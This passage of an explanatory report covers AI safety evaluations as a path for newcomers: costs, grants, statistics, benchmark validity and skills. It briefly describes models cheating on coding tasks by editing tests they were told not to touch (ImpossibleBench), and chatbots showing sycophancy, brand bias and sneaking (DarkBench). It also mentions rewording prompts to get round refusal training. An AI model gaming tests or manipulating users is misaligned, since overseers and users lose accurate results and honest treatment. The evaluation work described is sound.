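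METR paid $50–100 an hour plus bonuses of $25–150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If everyone earned those rates, basic pay alone would have come to between $126,000 and $253,000. Even METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the 2026 version of its collection that are expected to take a person eight hours or more.

Projects also often have to hire specialists to write the tasks, because a benchmark of dangerous abilities has to be hard enough that strong models don't immediately get everything right. The problems may need to be ones that would take other specialists days to solve. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave the Algorithmic Research Group $1,052,500 to develop tests of whether agents can speed up AI research. The grant covers much more than writing tasks, but it gives some idea of the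 cost.

An agent that runs code needs an isolated machine so it can't damage the tester's computer or reach systems outside the test. A small project can use free software on a laptop, but large projects need many machines at once. Kapoor and colleagues built a system to run hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut their testing time from weeks to hours. Before they had standard tools, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. They also paid for runs whose results they had to discard, because they discovered only afterward that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agent.

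Free tools have lowered some of these costs. In 2026 UK AISI released an *Engineering Playbook* that explains how it isolates agents, logs model calls and hosts large models itself. According to the playbook, most teams attempting serious evaluations had built these systems from scratch. Inspect saves newcomers much of the work, and Inspect Evals has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own evaluation software, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build.

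Even for an experienced team, running the tests is only part of the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, about 1,000 attempts per model should in theory take a day. In practice, the process takes at least one to two weeks because machines break, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating.

### Access to models

A newcomer can pay to use any model that a developer sells to the public, but testing a model before its release requires an invitation from the developer. These pre-release tests matter most for the decision to release the model. When METR tests an unreleased model, it also has to set up access controls and deal with faults in an unfamiliar API.

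Public models have safeguards that interfere with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so evaluators often want a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers rarely give strangers access to such a version.

Safeguards can also distort ordinary tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards sometimes interrupted tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI development, and an older Claude model finished the work. Zapier, a software company, tested Opus 5.5 on office automation without an older model to take over, and counted each interruption as a failure. Anthropic says this made the score lower than the model would achieve in practice. An independent tester who uses the public API therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. This is useful for learning what customers can do with a model, but it can seriously understate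 what the model could do without safeguards.

Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that outside evaluators already struggled to get access to models, and that tighter security at the developers would make access harder. It also described external tests as rushed, with too little time to reach firm conclusions. Models with downloadable weights avoid much of this problem, because anyone can inspect and fine-tune them. But the best of these are usually some months behind the leading models, and the largest need expensive hardware or a hosting company.

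### How other research areas compared

Interpretability research was also cheap for newcomers who worked on small open models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and runs on an ordinary laptop. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released 16 models called Pythia, with copies of each saved at 154 points in its training, so researchers could study how a model changes as it learns without having to pay to train one. Agent foundations research is mostly mathematics, so it needed hardly any computing power.

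Low cost was a poor reason to prefer evaluations to interpretability, but evaluations had the advantage of letting researchers on small budgets study more capable models. An interpretability researcher needed a model's weights and enough hardware to hold them, which limited most newcomers to small models. For a few dollars, an evaluator could test the most capable models on sale and learn something about systems that people actually used.

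Research on scalable oversight more often needed training runs, because many experiments test whether feedback from a weaker supervisor improves a stronger model. Other experiments only prompt existing models, for example by having two of them debate in front of a judge, and cost about as much as an evaluation. Training a small model is affordable too. At $2.50 an hour for a powerful chip, the rate Hugging Face uses, a 12-hour run costs $30. An experiment with five settings and three repeats would cost $450, plus the cost of failed attempts.

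That is much more than a $12.50 question set, but far less than a large agentic test. Hugging Face notes that a laboratory that can afford to fine-tune a medium-sized model may no longer be able to afford the benchmarks that researchers take seriously. Evaluations used to cost less than training experiments, but the most demanding ones now cost more.

### Grants for evaluation work

Funders offered large sums for evaluations, but mainly for expensive ones. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of agents on realistic, consequential tasks. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million, including money for API use, over six months to two years. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. Some grants were smaller than this range. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* page lists a $100,000 grant for a benchmark of how well language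 models forecast events.

The call was open to anyone, including people working independently. However, it excluded tests of a model's values or alignment, as well as tests in which a model simply answers a prompt. These were the cheapest projects and the easiest for a newcomer to do alone.

A second call in 2025 offered $200,000 to $5 million per project. Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests of dangerous abilities in agents, better methods for measuring and predicting capabilities, and better access for outside evaluators. The first form was meant to take no more than an hour, but running a project of that size was much harder than applying. A newcomer was more likely to benefit by joining a team that had won a grant.

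Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, also from 2025, was broader and suited beginners better. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months on grants ranging from quick payments for API use to money for starting an organisation, and it encouraged people who had barely thought about the listed topics to apply.

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. The 2025 evaluation call has closed, and more general funding seems to have replaced it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline in January 2026. The research funder Schmidt Sciences accepted proposals until May 2026 for work on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists grants of up to $1 million and grants of $1 million to more than $5 million, both open to individuals.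 Coefficient Giving's technical team also still considers unsolicited proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* page says that a fellow working with the team might help draft a future call. For a project that needs a few hundred dollars, a small grant like those the Long-Term Future Fund gave to MATS fellows would fit better.

### What a newcomer can still afford alone

Question sets, including those that test a model's tendencies, remain affordable. Short agentic tests are also affordable if the tester keeps them small. For example, giving 2 models 3 attempts each at 20 tasks, with 200,000 tokens per attempt, would cost $120 at $5 per million tokens. The tester can find most of the test's faults on a cheap model and pay for a leading one only at the end.

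Some useful work needs almost no model calls. Kapoor and colleagues published all the transcripts from their $40,000 of tests, about 2.5 billion tokens. A newcomer can search them for cheating, broken tasks or repeated mistakes without paying for new attempts. Adding an existing question-and-answer benchmark to Inspect Evals is also cheap, although checking an agentic one against its published scores may cost hundreds of dollars.

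Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to do alone. A success on a small budget shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with 20 times as many tokens, a better scaffold or no safeguards. An independent newcomer can therefore afford to find a worrying behaviour or measure how a tendency changes with the prompt, but usually needs an employer or a large grant to rule an ability out.

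## How quickly did an evaluation produce a result that others could judge?

A newcomer could get a first number from an evaluation within a day and finish a small project in a weekend to a few weeks. Outsiders could also read the result easily, because it was usually a percentage or a conversation. Both the speed and the readability were attractive, but neither made the result correct. Many tests were too small to support the comparisons people drew from them, or measured something other than what their names suggested.

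### Getting a first number

Apollo Research's January 2024 guide breaks "just measure something and iterate" into six steps. Suppose a newcomer wants to know how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

1. Pick an interesting quantity, here the rate at which the model backs down.
2. Play with the model to find a crude measure. The newcomer asks ten questions in a chat window, objects to each correct answer and counts the retreats.
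3. Make the procedure formal. The newcomer writes 100 questions with known answers, fixes the wording of the objection and runs everything through an API.
4. Look for weaknesses. Perhaps the model was only guessing at some answers, so it had little to give up.
5. Refine and extend the test, for example by keeping only the questions that the model reliably gets right and by trying several objections.
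6. Repeat until the evaluation is sound enough to use.

The second step in Apollo Research's guide takes about an hour and produces a number. According to Apollo, many questions in the young field were simple enough that most progress came from doing straightforward tasks quickly, and less from deep or formal insight. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's head and the guide's main author, recommended a hands-on project even to people new to language models, partly because it would soon show them whether they enjoyed the work. According to the guide, however, the most important evidence might come from a few well-designed experiments that take weeks or months of thought before anyone runs them.

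*Fit testing AI benchmarking* (McKenna, 2026) describes how long one first project took. Declan McKenna, an iOS engineer, was taking a career break to try other work. He had spent a summer on AI safety courses and an autumn applying for half a dozen fellowships and courses. He then stopped applying for fellowships because he worried that applications would use up the time he needed for projects.

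In February 2026 he contacted CaML, a group that builds benchmarks that measure how compassionate models are towards animals and other non-human beings. CaML asked him to add one of its benchmarks, MORU, to Inspect Evals. Within three weeks he had finished the project and the maintainers had accepted his code. It was his first project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty) has 67 scenarios, each in English, Malay and Hindi, for a total of 201 questions. In one scenario, a geologist on Jupiter's moon Europa wants to drill faster, which would probably kill any organisms nearby. In another, engineers offer the model 10 points of mathematical reasoning if it gives up 2 points of compassion. Two language models grade the replies on up to 16 dimensions, such as whether a reply admits uncertainty or offers a less harmful option. Inspect Evals'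 *MORU* page gives results for five models, dated 20 February. Each model answered every question three times, which took between 25 and 79 minutes, so a developer who finds a mistake can fix it and rerun the test the same day. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 84%, and Grok 4.1 Fast lowest, at 71%. Another of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of the two graders, so it helped to grade its own replies.

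The three weeks don't include designing the benchmark, which CaML had already done. Code review is also a narrower check than peer review. The reviewer could see whether the software worked and met the collection's standards, but nobody could compare the scores with published ones, because the paper on MORU was unfinished. A later version of the dataset fixed faults in four of the Malay and Hindi items. Still, McKenna had public work to show after three weeks, which months of courses and applications had not given him.

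Hackathons were even quicker. *Hackathon sur la manipulation par l'IA* advertised a 48-hour event to build benchmarks for manipulation by AI and defences against it. The prizes included $2,000 and a fast track to Apart Research's fellowship.

Feedback on theoretical work is slower and less regular. Someone in agent foundations might spend months looking for a good definition of a goal. A counterexample can show in an afternoon that a definition is bad, but no similar test shows that one is useful. A newcomer usually needs a senior researcher to judge that, and even MATS mentors had little time for such discussions. An unfinished proof is also hard to show to an employer, whereas an evaluator who finds that a model hardly ever misbehaves still has a result.

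Comparing the speed of evaluations and theoretical work makes evaluations look slightly better than they are. An evaluator learns a model's score within minutes but may not learn for months whether the test measures the right thing, whereas a theorist with a correct proof has established that a claim is true.

### Why outsiders could read the result

A percentage score needs little explanation. Jason Wei, who had made two fairly popular benchmarks, argues in *Successful language model evals* that a good score has to mean something significant and easy to understand, such as doing better than people. He could not think of a great benchmark without a single headline number. He admired BIG-Bench, a huge collection of varied tasks, but thought it never caught on because it was so inconvenient to run.

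Readers can judge a transcript without knowing how the model works. In *ImpossibleBench*, they can see an instruction not to edit the tests and then see the model edit them. A transcript may not be typical, though, because the tester may have tried a hundred prompts to get it. Employers could run a newcomer's code, reviewers could inspect the tasks, and journalists could quote a number or a reply. Work that others could check this easily was valuable to people who lacked a publication record.

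DarkBench, a test of manipulation by chatbots, reached all sorts of readers. It grew out of Apart Research's hackathons, though its six authors weren't all newcomers. Esben Kran founded Apart and Sami Jawhar worked at METR, while two others described themselves as independent. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, took the idea of a "dark pattern" from the design of websites and apps, where it means a feature that manipulates users against their own intentions. They tested for six patterns:

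- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or trying to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend
- sycophancy, or dishonestly reinforcing what the user already believes
- anthropomorphism, or presenting itself as a person
- harmful generation, such as giving advice for crimes
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it.

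Kran and colleagues defined each pattern, wrote some prompts by hand and had language models produce more in the same style. They then reviewed the new prompts and rewrote some, ending up with 660. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three of those models graded all 9,240 replies. On average, the models showed the pattern being tested 48% of the time. Rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

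ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper by Kran and colleagues for an oral presentation, a format it reserves for a small share of its papers. The page for the *Dark Patterns AI Hackathon*, a later event in Zürich, cites the paper as the event's inspiration and invites people with no experience. Zhang, Mei and colleagues extended the approach in *DarkBench+*. They criticised existing benchmarks for covering too few categories and for neglecting reasoning models and differences between languages.

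DarkBench also received press coverage, helped by good timing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Fast Feed's *Beyond sycophancy* presented DarkBench as a way to expose such behaviour, although flattery was the pattern DarkBench had found least often.

The headline number was also easy to misread. Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke dark patterns, and they tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their chat products, so 48% doesn't mean that chatbots manipulate people in half of ordinary conversations. Their abstract also describes some models as "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, which goes further than their evidence, because testing replies can show favouritism but not the intention behind it.

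### Too few tasks

Suppose a model solves 15 of 50 tasks, a success rate of 30%. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the kind of task that matters, the measured rate will differ from the true one by chance. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

If a model solves 15 of 50 tasks, the usual 95% interval for its success rate extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 17% to 43%. If a second model solves 20 of 50 similar tasks, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. Testing both models on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task usually helps. Adding tasks helps slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Halving a model's standard error takes 200 tasks, and narrowing its interval to 5 points either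 side takes about 320.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that even that interval is too narrow for small tests. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, but the approximation is poor when there are few results. In simulated tests of 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model fails every task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly makes the result look certain.

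Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better with small samples. The Wilson interval runs from 19% to 44% for 15 successes in 50 tasks, and from 0% to 7% for no successes in 50. A newcomer who watched a model fail 50 hacking tasks therefore couldn't rule out a success rate of one in 14.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. MORU's 603 answers per model come from only 67 scenarios, and a model that handles a scenario badly in English may well do so in Malay. If each answer were simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 74% would have a standard error of 1.8 points with 603 independent answers and 5.4 points with 67. The true figure is probably between the two. The three lowest-scoring models are within 3 points of each other, so their order may be due to chance.

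Established researchers also often neglect statistical uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes capability testing in general as "low-n sampling of a vast latent space", meaning that testers try a few examples out of an enormous range of possible behaviour.

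### Weak elicitation, leaked questions and proxies

Adding tasks to an evaluation won't correct an error that affects every task in the same way. Weak elicitation is one such error, and it makes a model look less able than it is. A small token budget can cause it, and so can the answer format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from Stanford's HELM. On ten benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. On four others, where a program accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, the correlation was 0.25. HELM's prompts included sample answers, while those used by Desai and colleagues did not. The comparison covers only three models, so the exact figures are unreliable, but this kind of mistake is easy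 to make and overlook.

Newcomers are poorly equipped to notice when an evaluation understates a model's abilities. Apollo Research found that much of the skill of getting a model to perform is informal and hard to pass on to someone with less experience. Even an expert can't test for everything in advance. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that a test before release can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model can keep improving through repeated attempts.

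Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. If the questions and answers were in its training data, the model may remember the answers without being able to do the task. Newcomers who reuse old questions take this risk, as do many professionals. About 43% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review took some of their material from existing ones. Writing new questions avoids the problem at first, but once the author publishes them so that others can check and use the test, they can end up in the training data of later models.

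A test can also measure a proxy, something related to its target but different from it. In one item from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

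Tests that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and safety benchmarks did worse by this standard than capability benchmarks in this study. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often disagreed with others of the same name. Because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated tendencies, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. Bean and colleagues found similarly loose language. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 48% used a contested definition.

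How a test is scored can matter more than its subject. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests that Desai and colleagues compared, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Tests judged by a language model mostly formed their own group. DarkBench and MORU both use such judges, so their scores may partly reflect the judges' biases. Kran and colleagues used three judges for this reason, and still found that Gemini judged brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two did.

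Tests of dangerous knowledge have the same difficulty. Igor Ivanov compared BioLP-bench, a test of biology skills he made, with ProtocolQA, which is meant to test similar skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. The two models were nearly equal on ProtocolQA but far apart on BioLP-bench, and Ivanov said nobody knew why. He accepted that the results for a later model, OpenAI's o1, looked consistent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a harder test, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22% in their own specialities. A model that beats them is good at solving laboratory problems on paper, but whether it would help an amateur make a weapon also depends on things the test leaves out, such as getting and handling materials.

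Some tests do behave as intended. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that turn down harmless requests, and Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, as expected. They have published all their scores, so a newcomer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing tests its scores correlate with. That would catch a mistake like BBQ's with fairly little effort, though a correlation based on only a few models would be unreliable.

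### How soon tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Larger test sets held up better, which puts a newcomer with 50 questions at a disadvantage. Tests written by experts also seemed to hold up better. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

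Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out, and 0.7 or above counts as high. It can be high even when all the scores are low, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be too hard to distinguish between current models.

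The count also depends on how test size is treated. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, so a test of 400 questions counts as 20. If the top models score about 90% on that test, it is highly saturated when the best and fifth-best are within about 6 points of each other. Using the full 400 questions would shrink that margin to about 1 point. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative on all 60 benchmarks, the order hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain, but the finding that some tests saturate much sooner than others is fairly solid.

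Scores can also plateau because a benchmark is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

Saturation of a valid test is still useful, because it shows that models have mastered the task. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two people who build benchmarks argue that saturation is less alarming than it looks and that AI can help write new benchmarks faster. Other researchers have turned to longer, messier tests. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* reports on an agent that built and published an iPhone app. Such a test is closer to real work, but a newcomer can't rerun it in an hour, and it produces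 a single success or failure rather than a percentage that others can compare.

### Do scores make guesses look rigorous?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that people build safety evaluations because they feel something must be done and building an evaluation counts as doing something. He wants an evaluation to meet four conditions: testers can measure the property rigorously, the score is informative over a wide range, not just around one threshold, the ability is clearly worrying, and the result leads to a useful response. He often sees proposals that meet none of them.

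He worries most about arbitrary choices. Each one gives the designer another chance, knowingly or not, to get the result they expected, and the final number doesn't show how many there were. He compares this with forecasts of AI risk, which he regards as basically guesses made to look objective by a calculation. He also thinks that evaluations, like other research, vary enormously in quality, and that people overlook this because evaluations are so easy to start.

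DarkBench's 48% average depends on which dark patterns Kran and colleagues chose to include. They experimented with nine, kept six, and averaged the six rates. Without sneaking the average would be 42%, and without sycophancy 55%. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises a related problem with benchmarks that mix many kinds of task. Their units are "squishy", so a rise of 10 points needn't mean the same progress at different places on the scale. The paper recommends using such scores only to put models in a rough order.

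A good reply to Ngo is that a published measurement gives critics something to correct. Kran and colleagues published the rate for every pattern in DarkBench, so anyone can recalculate the average. Critics could also check the forecast Ngo criticises most, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, which she based on comparisons with biology. One commenter, who largely agreed with Ngo about the forecast, thought its more obvious error was to treat an upper limit as a middle estimate. Critics could find that error because Cotra had written out her steps, which they couldn't have done with a private hunch. An evaluation's designer can also leave fewer choices to argue about, as Zhong and colleagues did with their impossible coding tasks.

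This reply holds only if the designer publishes the tasks, the grading and the transcripts, and somebody reads them. To people who see only the headline number, the evaluation looks rigorous, but they can't check whether it is. The reply also doesn't address Ngo's fourth condition, since a test can be open, careful and correct even if nobody has decided what to do about a bad score.

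## Which skills did evaluation work call for, and who already had them?

Evaluation work called mainly for programming, experience getting language models to do things, and careful experimental design. Software engineers could already program and could learn to work with models in a few weeks, but many had never designed an experiment. The work required less machine learning theory than most other technical AI safety research, which made it a natural choice for engineers changing fields.

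### What Apollo Research's guide asks for

The beginner's guide by Apollo Research starts with "LLM steering", the ability to get a large language model to do specific things. An evaluator can reword the prompt, sometimes to get around the model's refusal training. They can also build a scaffold or fine-tune the model. For behaviour over many steps, the guide recommends reinforcement learning.

Prompting needs no ML theory, and scaffolding needs mostly ordinary programming. The two kinds of training are harder because the evaluator has to spread the job over several chips, choose settings such as the learning rate and, for reinforcement learning, often build a second model that scores the first one's output.

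Much of the rest of the list is software engineering: connecting to APIs, storing results, and making simple tools for colleagues. Evaluators also need what the guide calls a scientific mindset. Most results have several possible explanations, so a good evaluator thinks of the alternatives and designs experiments to tell them apart. Writing matters because the results go to colleagues, outside collaborators and sometimes regulators.

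Apollo Research's guide says evaluations "do not require as much background knowledge as many other fields", so newcomers can make useful contributions very early. Apollo was recruiting evaluators, so it had a reason to make the field look approachable. But the claim is fairly modest, because it is about getting started. The guide also says that most people are much better scientists after a PhD, and Apollo expects specialised skills to matter more as the field matures.

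### How the work compares with an engineering job

The table matches the seven steps of *ImpossibleBench*, the test of cheating on code described earlier, to skills and to familiar engineering tasks.

| Step | What the step involved | Main skill | Similar engineering task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a property | Deciding to measure cheating on unit tests | Threat modelling, experimental design | No close equivalent |
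| Write tasks | Altering existing tests and discarding faulty ones | Experimental design, prompting | Writing tests, cleaning data |
| Build the scaffold | Giving the model a loop, a shell and an editor | Software engineering | Building a service around an API |
| Run models | Sending hundreds of tasks to eight models | Software engineering | Running large batch jobs |
| Score the results | Counting every pass as cheating | Experimental design, statistics | Automated checks, data analysis |
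| Read the transcripts | Finding four ways of cheating | Familiarity with models | Debugging from logs |
| Report | Publishing the tasks, code and cheating rates | Writing | Writing documentation |

The resemblance is closest in the middle of the table. In its advice to software engineers, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, explains that an evaluation left running overnight may partly fail because a model provider's server times out or the tester has sent too many requests. An engineer can make the program retry only the failed samples, manage every provider's request limits in one place, and build a dashboard that shows what failed and why. Anyone who has kept a busy web service running will have dealt with similar problems. The advice was written by someone who had worked in neither engineering nor AI safety research, but who took feedback from people who had, including two of Apollo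 Research's evaluation staff.

The iOS engineer who added MORU to Inspect Evals had the same impression. He found the work "surprisingly familiar" even though he was writing Python instead of Swift. He was building tools, following a specification and making sure tests covered his code. Of everything he tried during his career break, this was the closest to his old job. He also thought creating an evaluation was "probably one of the easier tasks" and that maintaining a framework might be more interesting. However, he didn't have to design the benchmark, so his experience is weak evidence about the first two steps in the table.

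Engineers were useful in other research areas too. BlueDot also suggests that they improve TransformerLens, an interpretability library, or make training runs use chips more efficiently. But an engineer could do more of an evaluation project alone. In its guide to one-week projects, BlueDot says that reproducing a finding from scratch is more feasible for papers on evaluations or elicitation, because they don't require deep ML expertise.

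### What employers asked for

The early job advertisements mostly support Apollo Research's claim. Around autumn 2023, ARC Evals advertised for a *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus* to improve a web interface for testing models, where a model proposed several next actions in a task, a person or the model picked one, and contractors rated the options. Strong coding was essential, but ML skills were only "nice-to-have". ARC Evals warned that most of the coding would be fairly straightforward and that the team would probably use models only through APIs.

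Some early jobs did need ML skills. In another advertisement for the same team, the Alignment Research Center described the job's mission as fine-tuning language models. In an early advertisement for research engineers, METR accepted experience in either Python programming or ML research engineering.

Later engineering posts often called for more experience, but still not in ML research. Apollo Research's *Evals Software Engineer*, from May 2025, required production-quality Python, which applicants could demonstrate through five years of professional work, maintaining a popular open-source tool, or building a company's software from the start. For its *Senior Software Engineer* role, also from 2025, METR asked for seven years of experience or equivalent expertise. In March 2026, METR (2026) sought someone with at least eight years of cloud experience to run its evaluation infrastructure,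 which can have many thousands of isolated environments running at once, and treated familiarity with AI safety as a bonus.

In its October 2025 posting for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo Research welcomed self-taught applicants but wanted them to have done experiments on scheming, control and evaluations, and to have a record of excellent scientific writing. By contrast, METR's summer 2026 posting for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* required software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and listed research taste and writing as bonuses.

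| Job | Date | Years of experience | ML research experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Evals, generalist engineer | About autumn 2023 | None stated | Not required |
| Apollo Research, software engineer | May 2025 | 5, or other evidence of skill | Not required |
| METR, senior platform engineer | 2025 | 7, or equivalent | Not required |
| Apollo Research, research scientist or engineer | October 2025 | None stated | Experiments on scheming, control and evaluations |
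| METR, cloud engineer | March 2026 | At least 8 | Not required |
| METR, evaluation execution | Summer 2026 | None stated | Not required |

The rise in years of experience requested doesn't prove that the same job became harder to qualify for. ARC Evals wanted a generalist to build prototypes, while METR's later roles were for senior engineers running large systems. METR also advertised an internship for autumn 2026. *Platform Engineer, Intern* lists Linux, low-level programming and some knowledge of language models, but none is strictly required, and evidence of learning quickly matters more. Advertisements are also partly wish lists, and most of these encouraged people who didn't meet every requirement to apply.

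Apollo Research's jobs became more specialised, as its guide had predicted. Its *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) describes a job centred on testing unreleased models. About every two weeks, the team runs thousands of attempts across hundreds of environments. Staff use language models to search the transcripts, follow up anything surprising with further experiments, send the best evidence to the developer and answer its questions. The advertisement lists strong programming, an eye for patterns in messy data and clear writing as requirements, but not research experience. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* (2026) lists nearly the same requirements.

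The ML skills moved to a separate post, Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*. For this role, Apollo looks for people who have trained language models by reinforcement learning, have strong quantitative skills or have thought deeply about scheming, though it doesn't expect one person to offer everything. The guide included training models under "LLM steering", but an engineer could now be hired to run evaluations without that experience.

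A few employers wanted less programming. In a 2026 advertisement for an evaluations researcher, Epoch AI asked for good judgement about what AI systems can do, clear writing and enough "light coding" to analyse results.

Apollo Research's claim is therefore well supported if "background knowledge" means ML theory or a research degree, but misleading if readers take it to mean that employers expected little knowledge of any kind. An engineer who has spent seven years building reliable systems has a great deal of background knowledge, acquired outside AI safety. A philosophy student or a new graduate with little programming experience would have had much more to learn.

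### How ARENA's participants rated themselves

ARENA, the London bootcamp, spends a week each on evaluations, interpretability and reinforcement learning, which allows a rough comparison of the three. Participants rated their competence in each subject before and after the course, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The figures below come from ARENA's reports on its seventh course, in January and February 2026, and its eighth, that summer.

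| Subject | ARENA 7.0 rating (29 people) | Weeks to learn alone | ARENA 8.0 rating (26 people) | Weeks to learn alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 1.6 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 to about 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 |

Participants in both cohorts finished the course most confident about evaluations. They thought they could have learned that material alone in about half the time either of the other topics would have taken. The summer cohort believed the week of teaching had saved them only about two days of full-time study, and ARENA concluded that they could have learned much of the material independently. This is good evidence that evaluations were easy to start learning.

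It is weaker evidence that participants had learned to make good evaluations. Some of the summer group wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including guidance on baselines and statistical significance. They also said the exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. A faulty evaluation can run without errors and produce a plausible score, so beginners may overestimate their skill.

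The order of the course may also have raised the ratings for evaluations. Participants studied interpretability first, then reinforcement learning, then evaluations. They completed the final survey one week after finishing evaluations and three weeks after finishing interpretability. They had also had two more weeks of practice with models and code when they started evaluations than when they started interpretability.

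The results also depended on how the question was worded. Summer participants' average confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1, while their confidence in identifying a circuit, a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, rose from 4.3 to 7.9. On these narrower questions, confidence rose slightly more for interpretability than for evaluations in both the summer and winter groups. Confidence in evaluation design started higher in both groups, which fits the idea that newcomers already had some of the skills.

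ARENA later asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate. In the winter group, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right. Most of the summer group thought their ratings had been about right, though a significant minority thought they had been too low. These answers are also self-assessments, so they can't confirm whether the original ratings were accurate. ARENA had also selected for strong technical ability, accepting only a small share of the 571 applicants for the summer course. Less experienced newcomers would probably have taken longer to learn the same skills.

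Although evaluations were easy to learn, only 1 of the 26 summer participants and 4 of the 29 winter participants chose them as their favourite part of the course, compared with 9 and 15 for interpretability. Some of the summer group found the evaluation exercises less polished, so the teaching may explain part of the difference. Still, these numbers make it seem unlikely that newcomers chose evaluations mainly because the work was more interesting.

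### What engineers often lacked

An engineer testing a program usually has a specification that says what it should do. An evaluator has to decide what "deceptive" or "good at biology" means before writing any tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the social scientists' term "construct" for such a property, which nobody can measure directly in the way they can measure a person's height. Researchers have to infer it from several imperfect indicators. In a simple model with two abilities, a benchmark score looks like this:

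score = a × (ability 1) + b × (ability 2) + error

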